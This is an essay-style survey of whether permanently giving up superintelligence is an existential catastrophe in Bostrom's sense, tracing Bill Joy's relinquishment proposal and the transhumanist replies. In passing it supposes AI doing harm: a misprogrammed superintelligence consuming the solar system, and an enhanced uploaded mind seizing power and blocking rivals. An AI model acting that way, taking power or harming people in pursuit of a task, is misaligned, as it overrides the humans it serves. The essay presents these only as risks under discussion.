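# Permanent Relinquishment of Superintelligence as an Existential Catastrophe

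## What it means to give up superintelligence for good

Permanent relinquishment of superintelligence means deciding never to build a machine that far exceeds the best human minds, and keeping to that decision for as long as humanity lasts. In a hypothetical world that does this, ten billion people live in good health and at peace. They have weighed the dangers of superintelligence, decided against it, closed the laboratories and let the expertise lapse. Medicine, farming and other technologies improve for a few more centuries and then level off, and hardly anybody minds. A thousand generations later people still live this way, and most would say their ancestors chose well.

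These people have suffered an existential catastrophe as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) divides such catastrophes into four classes. One is human extinction. Another is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that is feasible. The other two cover civilisations that reach maturity and then waste it or lose it. The world of ten billion is permanently stagnant, and Bostrom describes the classes other than extinction as "of comparable seriousness" to extinction. He put the idea more loosely in a 2023 interview with UnHerd, saying that the human story could end early through literal extinction or through getting locked for good into "some radically suboptimal state".

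The term "existential catastrophe" can cover a contented world as well as a dead one, though most people would hesitate to use it for both. Bostrom's examples make the term easier to accept because they tend to be grim. He described to UnHerd a surveillance dystopia that nobody could ever overthrow. But *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which introduced the definition, also cites Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose citizens are mostly quite happy. Bostrom points out that the criteria for extinction and stagnation are purely descriptive, so one can tell whether a world has stagnated without first asking whether life there is good.

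It does matter that the ten billion people in the imagined world let their expertise lapse, because they can no longer build superintelligence easily and quickly. In a note to the 2013 paper, Bostrom explains that a mature civilisation need not deploy every advanced technology, as long as it could develop and deploy them easily and quickly if it chose. A people that kept this ability but declined to build superintelligence might therefore escape the classification.

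### Superintelligence, transhumanism and two views of value

A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Here the term nearly always means an artificial one, although Bostrom's 2002 paper also considers a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced. Much of the recent debate uses the term AGI (artificial general intelligence), roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities. Bostrom (2026) draws no exact line between AGI and superintelligence in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, because the paper's arguments do not depend on one.

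Giving up superintelligence for good means giving up its benefits as well as avoiding its dangers. Bostrom treated it as both a danger and a remedy from the start. The 2002 paper lists badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity could go extinct, and gives the example of a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Yet the same paper recommends getting superintelligence early, because it would help against other dangers, such as hostile uses of nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules). By 2026 Bostrom was putting much more weight on medical benefits, including cures for all diseases and therapies that would restore old people to youthful health.

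Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), by the philosopher Max More, describes a "drive to transcend our existing limitations", including emotional and spiritual limitations as well as bodily ones. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a profile of Bostrom, calls the transhumanists a "fractious quasi-utopian movement" and Bostrom arguably their leading philosopher. In 2002 Bostrom measured this kind of catastrophe by whether humankind could still develop into "posthumanity", a society of beings whose minds, bodies and lifespans technology has greatly enhanced. A reader who doesn't want to become posthuman may well suspect that a transhumanist hope has shaped the definition of disaster. The 2013 wording replaces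 posthumanity with technological maturity, which reduces the grounds for that suspicion but doesn't remove them.

How much the world of ten billion has lost also depends on whose interests count. On the impersonal view, the lives of both existing people and possible future people count. On the version of the person-affecting view that matters here, only the interests of people who already exist count.

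The same world looks very different on the two views. Bostrom supposes that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years. Ten billion people at a time, each living a hundred years, would add up to 10¹⁷ lives. Bostrom's lower estimate for a civilisation that spreads through space and runs minds on computers is 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. On the impersonal view, the contented world has therefore realised about one part in 10³⁵ of what was possible. For anyone who doubts that a computer could house a mind, Bostrom's figure for biological humans alone is still 10³⁴ years of life. Several of the inputs are debatable, as Bostrom admits, but an error of a few orders of magnitude would hardly change the conclusion.

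On the person-affecting view, nearly all of this loss does not count, because nobody is worse off for never having existed. The remaining loss falls on people alive when the decision is made, whose illnesses a superintelligence might have cured and whose lives it might have extended by decades or centuries. That loss could be large, but it is of a different kind, and whether it outweighs the risk of building superintelligence is a separate question.

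### Delay, conditional ban and permanent relinquishment

Someone who wants to "stop AI" may mean any of three policies, and an argument against one often doesn't apply to the others.

Delay means developing a technology later than one could, while still intending to develop it. Bostrom's 2026 paper describes a clear example. Projects in the United States and China are level in a race to build a dangerous system, and the two countries agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to confirm that the biggest computing centres are idle. Work resumes when the period ends.

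A conditional ban has no fixed end date, and the authorities are to lift it once stated conditions are met. For example, a law might forbid anyone to deploy AGI until it has passed certain safety standards. Bostrom thinks such a rule might be better in theory than an outright ban, but doubts that anyone could write sensible criteria with enough precision. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord discusses a looser version, a moratorium on superintelligence that would stand until there is a compelling case for reversing it. A conditional ban could last a very long time, and if its conditions were impossible to satisfy, it would never end, whatever its supporters intended.

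Relinquishment is permanent if nobody ever reverses it, either because people hold to the decision or because they have lost the power to undo it. Bostrom also calls this a "permaban". An example would be a treaty in which every state renounces superintelligence forever, and which every state then keeps. The ten billion live under something like it.

Bostrom's classification applies only to permanent relinquishment, because his definition of existential risk requires that the loss of humanity's potential be permanent. In the 2013 paper, he counts a delay of even several million years as "brief" compared with the billions of years in which a civilisation could spread through space. So someone who campaigns for a ten-year pause, or for a ban until someone can demonstrate safety, is not campaigning for an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, though the campaign might, at most, raise the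 probability of one.

Bostrom's 2002 paper includes an exception, in which a long enough delay could also be a catastrophe. One of its categories covers futures that reach posthumanity but realise only a sliver of what would have been desirable. If a large part of what makes a future desirable is that people now alive get to share in it, Bostrom writes, then even a smooth transition to a posthuman world eighty years from now would be a major existential risk, because almost everyone alive today would have died first. Bostrom called the "if" loaded and declined to settle it. Accepting it amounts to building a person-affecting view into the definition, and anyone who does so can no longer be relaxed about a wait of millions of years.

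Giving up a technology permanently is not in itself an existential catastrophe. The computer scientist Bill Joy, whose essay in Wired (2000) began the modern argument about relinquishment, cited biological weapons as the model. The United States unilaterally stopped developing them, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 followed. If every state renounced these weapons forever, humanity would lose nothing that Bostrom's definition protects. Superintelligence is different because Bostrom counts the ability to create superintelligent minds as part of technological maturity, and because a superintelligence could help humanity reach much of the rest sooner.

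In practice it can be hard to tell whether a proposal is for permanent relinquishment or for delay. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI under a treaty of unlimited duration, which looks like permanent relinquishment. But Bostrom observes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long wait, with a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide the planet through it. That would make their treaty a means of delay. Conversely, Bostrom warns in his 2026 paper that a short moratorium announced by governments could harden into a ban that nobody lifts.

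People living through a halt also cannot observe whether it is permanent, since the next generation might change its mind even after ten thousand years. Bostrom (2013) notes that a plateau becomes more likely to break over longer periods, either upwards towards maturity or downwards into collapse. Unless some mechanism locks a halt in place, the most we can say is that an actual ban has some probability of being permanent. The case of the ten billion is a catastrophe by stipulation, but a real government that signed a treaty would only be risking one.

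### The main texts, 2000 to 2026

- **April 2000.** Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, proposes in Wired that humanity relinquish the most dangerous work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics.
- **May 2000.** More replies for the Extropy Institute that relinquishment is both unworkable and unethical; the website KurzweilAI.net republishes the reply in February 2001.
- **October 2000.** The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, answers that these technologies are inevitable and calls for ethical guidelines and oversight; his website republishes the piece in April 2001.
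- **2002.** Bostrom defines existential risk, in a paper whose first version dates from 2001, so as to cover survival without development as well as extinction.
- **2003.** Bostrom argues in *Astronomical Waste* that each year of delay has an enormous cost in lives never lived, and that utilitarians should nonetheless maximise the safety of development over its pace.
- **2013.** Bostrom renames the 2002 paper's class of "crunches" permanent stagnation, and defines it by technological maturity instead of posthumanity.
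- **February 2026.** Bostrom asks when people now alive should want superintelligence, and finds that even a high risk of disaster can be worth accepting for their sake.

The last of these papers uses a different standard of value from the 2013 one. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, a newsletter on AI research, summed it up as the claim that superintelligence is worth pursuing for the sake of human health even at some risk to the species. That claim concerns people who already exist, whereas the case for ranking stagnation beside extinction rests chiefly on the impersonal view, which also counts the lives that would otherwise have come about. Bostrom had planned to analyse the timing from that side too, but explained on posting the paper online that he had set the topic aside for work that "might never get done". The 2026 calculations therefore cannot simply be added to the earlier argument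 as further support.

### Three questions about the contented world

The definition's implications for the ten billion, and for worlds that differ slightly from theirs, depend on what technological maturity requires and whether a people could reach it without superintelligence.

Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Under the definition, a halt that is sure to be permanent has no chance of such an outcome, so anyone who applies the rule strictly must prefer even a very dangerous attempt to build superintelligence. This is either a reason to build it or a reason to distrust the rule, depending on how bad the contented world would be. That can't be determined from a definition, and Bostrom himself writes that it is "on no account a conceptual truth" that existential catastrophes are bad.

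*Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a commentary on the UnHerd interview, reports that people who worry about existential risk commonly share Bostrom's view that never building superintelligence would be a tragedy. Bostrom's definition may not be why a permanent halt was kept out of consideration. Max More had rejected relinquishment in 2000, before the definition was in print. Bostrom himself gave a separate reason for setting bans aside in the paper that introduced the definition. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of any feasible technology with large commercial potential.

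## Bill Joy's proposal and the transhumanist replies

Bill Joy was chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems when he asked his own profession to hold back. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, dates his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met Ray Kurzweil at a conference and heard him predict that people would turn into robots or merge with them. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book. The passage that troubled Joy most described people so dependent on machines that switching the machines off would amount to suicide. Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people, and Joy was uncomfortable to find some merit in the reasoning.

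The essay drew attention largely because Joy had written it. The reporter John Markoff (2000) called him an "unlikely prophet" who had broken with his industry's usual optimism.

### Three technologies that can copy themselves

Joy wrote about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. Building a nuclear bomb had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had usually required large-scale operations. Joy expected the new technologies to require none of these, so that a small group or even one person could cause mass destruction with knowledge alone. He also worried that these technologies could replicate. A bomb goes off once, but an engineered organism or a tiny self-copying machine makes more of itself, and it may be impossible to stop. Much of Joy's work over 25 years had been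 on computer networks, where runaway copying at worst takes down the network. He thought it could do far greater damage in the physical world.

The disasters he feared are not alike. With genetic engineering it was mainly a plague, which somebody might release by accident, in war or as an act of terror. With nanotechnology it was "gray goo", microscopic machines that feed on living matter and turn it into copies of themselves. (Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, in their survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, prefer the term "global ecophagy".)

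Joy thought that computers would be powerful enough by 2030 to support an intelligent robot, and that a robot species able to make evolved copies of itself would soon follow. He took his picture of what might happen next from the roboticist Hans Moravec. When North and South America joined, northern mammals displaced almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years because they were slightly better adapted. In this scenario, robots could displace people without anyone misusing the technology. Joy's phrase "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" therefore suits germs and nanomachines better than it suits intelligent machines, and safeguards against malicious individuals would do little about this kind of competition. Joy mentions a superintelligent machine only once, in a quotation from Moravec, though he clearly feared machines more capable than people.

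Joy arrived at relinquishment by ruling out the alternatives. He argued that people who fled into space would leave most of humanity behind, and their problems might follow them. He thought defensive shields would come too late or do harm themselves. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, but Joy objected that it could attack the biosphere, as a human immune system sometimes attacks the body. He dismissed government regulation in a footnote as "not a comforting thought". He wanted people to hold back the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His argument depends on ruling out every alternative, and his case against regulation looks like the weakest. Many of the replies essentially argue that some mixture of regulation, safer design and defence would do better than Joy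 allowed.

### What Joy left open

Critics tended to assume that Joy wanted an end to genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. In his reply for the Extropy Institute, Max More describes the proposal as giving up all three along with "all associated fields". Joy's own text is less sweeping. He calls rice with built-in vitamin A probably a good thing if its developers take proper care, and says his main concern about genetic engineering is the narrower one of a plague. He writes of relinquishing "certain" technologies within the three fields. But he never lists them, and a call to limit knowledge is hard to keep narrow. He doesn't indicate which work in robotics, the field that matters most for superintelligence, he would give up.

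Joy also left the duration open, giving neither an end date nor conditions for resuming work. Some of what he wrote sounds permanent. He says certain knowledge is "best forgone", and he modeled his proposal on a weapons treaty of unlimited duration. Elsewhere he treats the problem as one of timing, arguing that nobody could build adequate shields "in the time frame of interest". He also writes that if humanity could agree on what it wanted, it might then understand what it should relinquish, which suggests he thought it was too early to decide. His proposal could therefore be permanent relinquishment, a conditional ban or a long delay. He never wrote that humanity must do without intelligent machines for as long as it exists, so it would be wrong to cite him for that claim.

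Joy's immediate goal was a much larger discussion of the dangers. He had raised them twice at Aspen Institute events and had asked the American Academy of Arts and Sciences to take them up alongside its work on arms control. Wired's *Rants & Raves* (2000), which printed readers' responses that July, also described continuing discussion as the goal.

### Inspection, oaths and the example of biological weapons

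Joy admitted that enforcement would be hard. He thought a ban on nuclear weapons had been fairly easy to verify because military and commercial uses of nuclear technology were reasonably separable and radioactivity is easy to measure. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics are thoroughly commercial, so inspectors would have to look inside ordinary companies, online as well as in laboratories, on an unprecedented scale. Joy expected strong resistance from people who valued their privacy and from firms with secrets to keep, and he suggested new intellectual property protections to make openness tolerable to the firms. Scientists and engineers would need a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, and the courage to report violations even at great personal sacrifice. Joy saw this as an answer to Hans Bethe, a senior Manhattan Project physicist who had called on all scientists to stop work on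 weapons of mass destruction.

Joy drew hope mainly from the United States' unilateral renunciation of biological weapons. As he explained the reasoning, these weapons take enormous effort to create, but once they exist, rogue states and terrorists can easily copy them. A country that pioneers them is therefore arming its enemies, and may be safer if it abstains, even without a guarantee that others will do the same. The same reasoning applies to any technology that is hard to develop but easy to copy.

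The precedent is weaker as evidence that governments can police a ban. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a large secret weapons programme for most of two decades. Renouncing these weapons also cost industry almost nothing, whereas giving up intelligent machines could cost it a great deal. Joy conceded that his three technologies were "much more commercial than military", and intelligent machines could be among the most valuable products ever made.

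Joy's other historical example was the Acheson–Lilienthal report, a proposal that failed. The report, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer worked on after the war, proposed that states hand dangerous nuclear work over to an international agency. A version of this plan went to the United Nations in June 1946 but was never adopted, and by 1955 both the United States and the Soviet Union had tested hydrogen bombs that aircraft could deliver. Joy counted the proposal as a form of relinquishment, although the agency would have kept control of the work that states gave up. He did not say whether a similar agency might work for intelligent machines, as a middle course between leaving them to companies and not building them.

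### What transhumanists had already said

Drexler had already considered suppressing the technology in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and thought it a poor strategy. If one researcher or country held back, others would take the lead, and a worldwide agreement would be difficult to verify when the work fits into a small laboratory. He preferred that open, cooperating democracies develop the technology first and build the shields that Joy later rejected.

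The week the magazine went on sale, transhumanists discussed Joy's essay on the extropian mailing list, where they had argued about such things for years. In that exchange, *Re: The Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), M. E. Smith observed that much of the essay paralleled Drexler's warnings. Smith still expected many on the list to disagree with Joy, because he treated the end of humanity as something people could and should prevent. The disagreement is partly about what counts as an end, since someone who hopes that people will change into something better does not regard the passing of "humanity as we know it", a phrase from the same exchange, as extinction.

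Transhumanists had recognised the dangers of technology independently of Joy, however. In an early introduction, *What is Transhumanism?*, Bostrom lists the extinction of intelligent life among technology's possible results and calls the risks "as enormous as the potential benefits". *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998), which More and Bostrom helped write, set out the movement's principles. An early wording said it would be tragic if the benefits of technology never arrived because of technophobia and needless prohibitions, and also tragic if intelligent life died out in a disaster or war involving advanced technology. If this wording goes back to 1998, as it appears to, then transhumanists were setting extinction beside unrealised benefits before Joy wrote on the subject, though they did not say that the two were equally bad. The current text, which the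 board of the organisation Humanity+ adopted in March 2009, no longer uses the word "tragic". Its signatories recognise that humanity could lose most or all of what it values, and they also believe that humanity's potential is still mostly unrealised.

The declaration was accompanied by a longer document, the Transhumanist FAQ. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, recalls that he produced the first version with major contributions from More and others, and that more than fifty people commented on drafts. By 2003 transhumanists officially recognised a moral duty to reduce existential risks, in Bostrom's broad sense of the term. They thought any estimate below 20 per cent was too optimistic for the chance of such a disaster before people could become posthuman. The transhumanists who rejected Joy's remedy therefore agreed with him about much of the danger.

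### Whether a ban can hold

More first objects that relinquishment cannot work. A ban on self-replicating technology protects people only if practically everyone obeys it. But the technologies could bring wealth, health and military power, so some of the world's six billion people, its companies and its governments will not obey. He argues that nobody can police them all, since governments could not even prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect. Kurzweil adds that in a competitive world, giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for a company or a nation.

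The nuclear example is weaker evidence against relinquishment than More suggests. Over fifty years after the first test, only a handful of states had nuclear weapons, so controls and treaties may well have slowed the spread without stopping it. Slowing the spread might be enough for a technology that takes a large and visible industrial effort, but not for a plague or a replicator if a single breach could be fatal. The danger of economic suicide falls on those who stop while their rivals continue, and it shrinks as more rivals join the ban.

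Difficulties of enforcement count much more heavily against a permanent ban than against a short one. If there is a one per cent chance each year that somebody breaks the ban, it has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting ten years, a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century, and less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting a thousand years. The one per cent figure is invented, and a government with good surveillance might reduce the risk over time.

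They also make permanent relinquishment less frightening. If More is right that no ban can hold, a contented world that bans superintelligence and never builds it is not a real prospect. It is possible to fear both a ban that fails and a ban that lasts forever, but the more likely one is, the less likely the other.

More and Kurzweil also fear what would happen if a ban failed. Kurzweil expects it to drive research underground, beyond the reach of ethics and regulation, until terrorists have a monopoly on the expertise. More compares unilateral relinquishment to unilateral disarmament. It is plausible that law-abiding researchers would stop while others continued, but less clear that the others could make progress alone. Kurzweil describes nanotechnology as the work of many projects with diverse goals, which a few outlaws without suppliers, journals or colleagues could hardly reproduce. They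 could succeed if knowledge alone is enough, as Joy believed, so the argument works best for someone who accepts Joy's view of the danger.

It also has to answer Joy's point about biological weapons, that responsible pioneers may give irresponsible people something to copy. All this depends on facts about enforcement, such as how much equipment the work needs and whether inspectors can find it. Where outlaws can make progress, even a temporary halt gives them time to do so, though less than a permanent one would.

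### Fine-grained relinquishment

Kurzweil also argues that the same fields of technology produce both benefits and dangers. He quotes Kaczynski, who wrote that nobody can keep the good parts of technology and throw away the bad, because medicine, for example, depends on chemistry, physics, biology and computer science. Kaczynski wanted to get rid of all technology. Kurzweil accepts his observation but concludes that people must keep the broad fields and manage the danger. He sees nanotechnology as simply the result of a general trend towards smaller devices.

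Kurzweil thinks the benefits and dangers of technology can be separated enough to give up some parts and keep the rest. He thinks that "relinquishment at the right level" belongs in a responsible policy, and that he and Joy disagree, if at all, about how broad it should be. One of his examples is a guideline that the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, had proposed for nanotechnologists, under which they would give up building physical things that can replicate in a natural environment. Another is a design by Merkle called the broadcast architecture, in which a replicating machine does not contain the instructions for copying itself and has to get them from a secure central server. The operators of the server can then prevent unwanted copying. Kurzweil notes that this cannot work for ordinary living things, because they carry their own instructions.

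His position makes sense if entanglement ties whole fields together but still lets engineers choose among designs. This is quite believable for replicators, because machines can do useful work in a factory without being able to survive outside it.

Although More is often remembered as rejecting relinquishment outright, he accepted the fine-grained sort if it was voluntary and a safer technological path was available. He mentioned Drexler's advice to design nanomachines that soon stop working without some ingredient that is rare in nature. But More expected careless or hostile developers to ignore such rules, and concluded that open societies should speed up their own research. He and Kurzweil differed over compulsion at least as much as over how narrow relinquishment should be. Kurzweil wanted oversight by regulators and computer-assisted surveillance by the police, while More thought that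 coercion would turn Joy's utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia".

Neither of them explained what fine-grained relinquishment would mean for superintelligence, and Kurzweil's principle allows two readings. Superintelligence might be one especially dangerous application within the broad field of AI, so a world that used AI in medicine and industry but never built superintelligence would be doing what Kurzweil recommends. Or superintelligence might be where the whole field leads, as he thought miniaturisation led to nanotechnology, and a ban would then have to stop ordinary AI progress well short of it. A permanent ban that also covered useful applications would forfeit them for good, while a pause would only delay them, and researchers might use the time to learn how to separate the useful applications from the dangerous ones.

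### Whether defence needs the same research

Freitas and Merkle argue in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that trying to block research would make the world more dangerous, because the attempts will fail and will slow the development of defences. Max More similarly called for better defences against nanotechnology and faster work on disabling engineered pathogens.

Kurzweil's test case is the computer virus, an artificial replicator that already existed. When viruses first appeared, people worried that they might destroy the networks they infected. People then developed defences, and Kurzweil puts the remaining damage at much less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit of computers and networks. He grants that computer viruses are not usually deadly, but thinks this strengthens his case, because people would respond far more intensely to a lethal replicator.

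An intense response can still fail, though. Programmers improved their defences by learning from successive attacks, but Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that nobody can learn by trial and error from a disaster that ends humanity. Joy offered little more than an analogy with autoimmune disease to support his claim that shields would be as dangerous as the things they guard against. In 2000 neither side could say with much confidence whether attack or defence would have the advantage.

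The defence argument applies to bans that some people would break, or that also prohibit protective research. If everyone obeyed a ban on artificial replicators, there would be none to defend against, though natural plagues would remain. A temporary halt to the most dangerous work might even help the defenders, as long as their own research continued.

### The sick and the dying

More's other main objection is moral. Billions of people suffer from illnesses that these technologies might cure, and he cannot reconcile letting them suffer with "any plausible ethical perspective". He describes ageing and death as an extinction of humanity, one person at a time. Kurzweil asks whether anyone should tell cancer patients that all bioengineered treatments are cancelled because someone might misuse the technology. Others who replied to Joy added that the poorest people may tolerate more risk from developments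 that could improve their lives.

This objection, unlike those about enforcement, gets stronger the better a ban works. It also counts against a temporary halt. Bostrom's 2002 paper gives a worldwide death rate of 150,000 people a day, or about 55 million a year. If a technology could prevent even a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to more than five million preventable deaths.

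Whether that is too great a loss depends on how likely the technology is to kill everyone. More agrees that relinquishment would be the rational and moral choice if it drastically reduced the odds of extinction and required little sacrifice, but he thinks the sacrifice would be large and the chance of success practically zero. He compares Joy to Pascal, who argued for belief in God by setting an infinite loss against a small sacrifice. But the size of the sacrifice depends on how much Joy wanted to give up. If medicine could go on developing without intelligent machines or free-living replicators, the lives lost would be those that medicine could save only with these technologies.

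### Two objections to deciding for ever

More goes further and says that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved humanity's odds of survival. He calls mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate" and quotes Nietzsche on the need for humanity to overcome itself. This is close to the idea behind Bostrom's classification, that humanity would lose something enormous if it survived without developing further. But More mostly declares that he values the pursuit of knowledge and the drive to transcend limits. He offers little to persuade a reader who prefers safety and stability, the values he attributes to Joy. His objection also applies only to a permanent halt, because a society that waits fifty years can still transcend its limits afterwards, even if many of its present members will have died by then.

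Critics outside the transhumanist movement doubted that anyone could foresee the effects of technologies well enough to choose which to give up. Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* excerpts a response by the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, who argues that people cannot say even with hindsight whether cars have been good for society on balance, so they can hardly decide in advance which technologies to forgo. He also doubted that faster chips would lead to smarter machines, a view that now looks mistaken. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who wrote about the social side of information technology, made a related point by recalling the 1950s, when enthusiasts predicted a small nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists predicted nuclear apocalypse.

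When people cannot foresee what a technology will do, they have good reason not to make permanent decisions about it. But their ignorance doesn't justify going ahead, since they also cannot know that the results will be tolerable. It seems to be a reason to prefer choices they can reverse, and a pause is easier to reverse than the release of a plague.

### Joy's supporters and his later work with Kurzweil

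Joy had support that the replies mostly did not address. David Forrest had written in 1989 about strict liability, a legal rule under which developers pay for the harm they cause even if they were not careless. He reasoned that no developer could pay for destroying the biosphere, so in theory nobody should develop nanotechnology under such a rule. Joy also quoted the astronomer Carl Sagan, who had imagined civilisations on many planets reaching the same dangerous stage. Some set limits on what they may do and survive, and others perish. Kurzweil reports that in public debates he often ended up defending Joy against critics who thought the technologies were unfeasible.

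In 2005 Joy and Kurzweil, the two men best known for disagreeing about relinquishment, agreed on a concrete case. They wrote a joint editorial against the decision to publish the genome of the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic. Withholding one dangerous genome while the rest of virology carries on limits the pursuit, or at least the spread, of knowledge, as Joy had wanted, and is fine-grained, as Kurzweil had wanted. Joy may still have hoped for much broader limits.

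Bostrom, himself a transhumanist, covers the replies in one sentence of his 2005 history. He writes that several people rejected Joy's bans, arguing that they were unrealistic, would forfeit great benefits and might increase the risk. He does not mention Kurzweil's partial agreement with Joy.

In a footnote to his 2002 paper on existential risk, Bostrom credits the controversy around Joy's essay with drawing attention to some of the dangers he discusses. He also thanks Joy, among others, for discussions that benefited the paper. The footnote appears in his list of ways intelligent life could go extinct. In the section on humanity surviving without ever becoming posthuman, he gives examples such as exhausted resources and a fundamentalist world government, but doesn't mention Joy or relinquishment.

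## How the definition makes a permanent halt a catastrophe

Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk is broad enough to include relinquishment, though his examples may leave it out. He defined an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The way he sorted the outcomes shows most clearly what he meant by this potential.

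### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom named his four classes of existential risk with T. S. Eliot's lines about the end of the world in mind. In a bang, a relatively sudden disaster kills off intelligent life. In a crunch, human life continues but humanity can never develop into posthumanity. In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it achieves only an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In one of his examples, a human mind copied into a computer makes itself vastly more intelligent, takes power and prevents anyone else from following. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value.

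In this scheme, a future in which people stay much as they are for good can only be a crunch, however healthy and peaceful it may be. It isn't a bang, because intelligent life survives, and it can't be a shriek or a whimper, because posthumanity never arrives.

Among Bostrom's causes of a crunch, relinquishment fits better under "misguided world government or another static social equilibrium" than under "technological arrest". By technological arrest, Bostrom means that becoming posthuman might be too technically difficult, so that people try and fail. He adds in a footnote that our activities couldn't properly be said to cause such an arrest, which rules out a deliberate ban. Under the other heading, he imagines a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that comes to dominate the world and uses surveillance or mind control to secure its rule. He says that a world government may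 not be the only stable order that could stop progress, and notes that in many places progress stood still or went backwards for long periods. A worldwide consensus against superintelligence would therefore qualify, even without a tyrant to enforce it.

In 2002, Bostrom thought a crunch was much less likely than a bang, and recommended looking more closely at crunches only if technological and economic development slowed substantially.

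Bostrom did make one remark that seems to condemn any retreat from technology. Without technology, he wrote, our chances of avoiding existential risks would "be nil". This follows from his definition of existential risks, under which, as he had just explained, failing to develop a technological civilisation would itself be an existential disaster. People who do without technology therefore cannot avoid such a disaster, whatever else happens to them. The remark is not a forecast that, for example, an asteroid would sooner or later kill a people who could not deflect it.

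Bostrom also made a forecast in 2013, noting that a stagnant humanity might not survive once the ageing sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, perhaps a billion years from now. That is a good reason to want space travel eventually, but it depends on evidence about the sun and gives people a very long time to prepare. The remark about nil chances also concerns technology in general, so it leaves open whether a society that gave up only superintelligence, and kept its telescopes and rockets, would be in the same position. (Bostrom calls the failure "technological arrest" here, using the phrase more loosely than he did in his list.)

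### From technological maturity to superintelligence

The 2013 definition adds the word "desirable": an existential catastrophe now either ends intelligent life or destroys humanity's potential for "desirable future development". The category of crunches became permanent stagnation, which Bostrom divides into three forms. In an unrecovered collapse, humanity permanently loses much of its present technology. In a recurrent collapse, civilisation keeps falling and recovering without ever getting beyond a certain level. In a plateau, progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above today's level but far below technological maturity. The contented world of ten billion is a plateau, and Bostrom gives the example of a stable global regime that might bring one about by blocking further technological change.

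Bostrom measures technological maturity against what people could achieve given enough time and no catastrophe. A mature civilisation could presumably settle space on a large scale with automated probes that copy themselves. It could also rework human biology, and build extremely powerful computers and use them to emulate human brains and create "entirely artificial types of sentient, superintelligent minds". These abilities matter to him because they would let people reach far more matter and energy by settling space, and get far more value out of both.

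The conclusion about superintelligence then takes five steps:

1. A technologically mature civilisation is able to create superintelligent minds.
2. A humanity that permanently relinquishes superintelligence never has this ability.
3. Such a humanity therefore never becomes technologically mature.
4. A humanity that survives without ever becoming mature is permanently stagnant.
5. Permanent stagnation is an existential catastrophe, so permanent relinquishment results in one.

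Bostrom supplies most of this argument. He lists the creation of superintelligent minds among the abilities of a mature civilisation, and later writes that such a civilisation would either be superintelligent or have superintelligent advisers. The claims about stagnation are his definitions. But he doesn't write that relinquishing superintelligence removes the ability to create it. That is an inference, and it fails for a civilisation that could build superintelligence but doesn't.

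Bostrom's test for a mature civilisation also doesn't strictly require superintelligence. He introduces his list of abilities with "for instance", and the test is whether productivity and control over nature are close to the maximum, so a civilisation that got that far without superintelligence would pass. That seems unlikely, since a mind that far exceeded people in practically every field would presumably find better ways of making almost everything. But this is a guess about engineering and doesn't follow from the definition.

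Neither paper states the conclusion outright. The closest Bostrom comes in 2013 is to say that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe", a tentative claim about altering people rather than about superintelligence. He stated the conclusion about superintelligence openly in a 2025 interview with Adam Ford, so the view can fairly be attributed to him if the papers are cited only for the premises.

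### Cases near the boundary

If superintelligence and radical enhancement are physically impossible, humanity suffers a crunch under the 2002 scheme because it never becomes posthuman, but it may still reach maturity under the 2013 definition, which measures maturity against what is feasible. The 2013 definition seems better here, since it is odd to call a limit set by the laws of physics a catastrophe. It also implies that a permanent ban on superintelligence is a catastrophe only if superintelligence is possible.

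Or suppose that a world bans thinking machines but lets people lengthen their lives and raise their own intelligence by biological means. Its inhabitants would in time become posthuman, so there would be no crunch. Whether they were also technologically mature would depend on what these much cleverer people could build if they wished, which might well include the forbidden machines. So giving up artificial superintelligence is a catastrophe only if people have no other way of reaching the same level of development, or if they block the other ways too.

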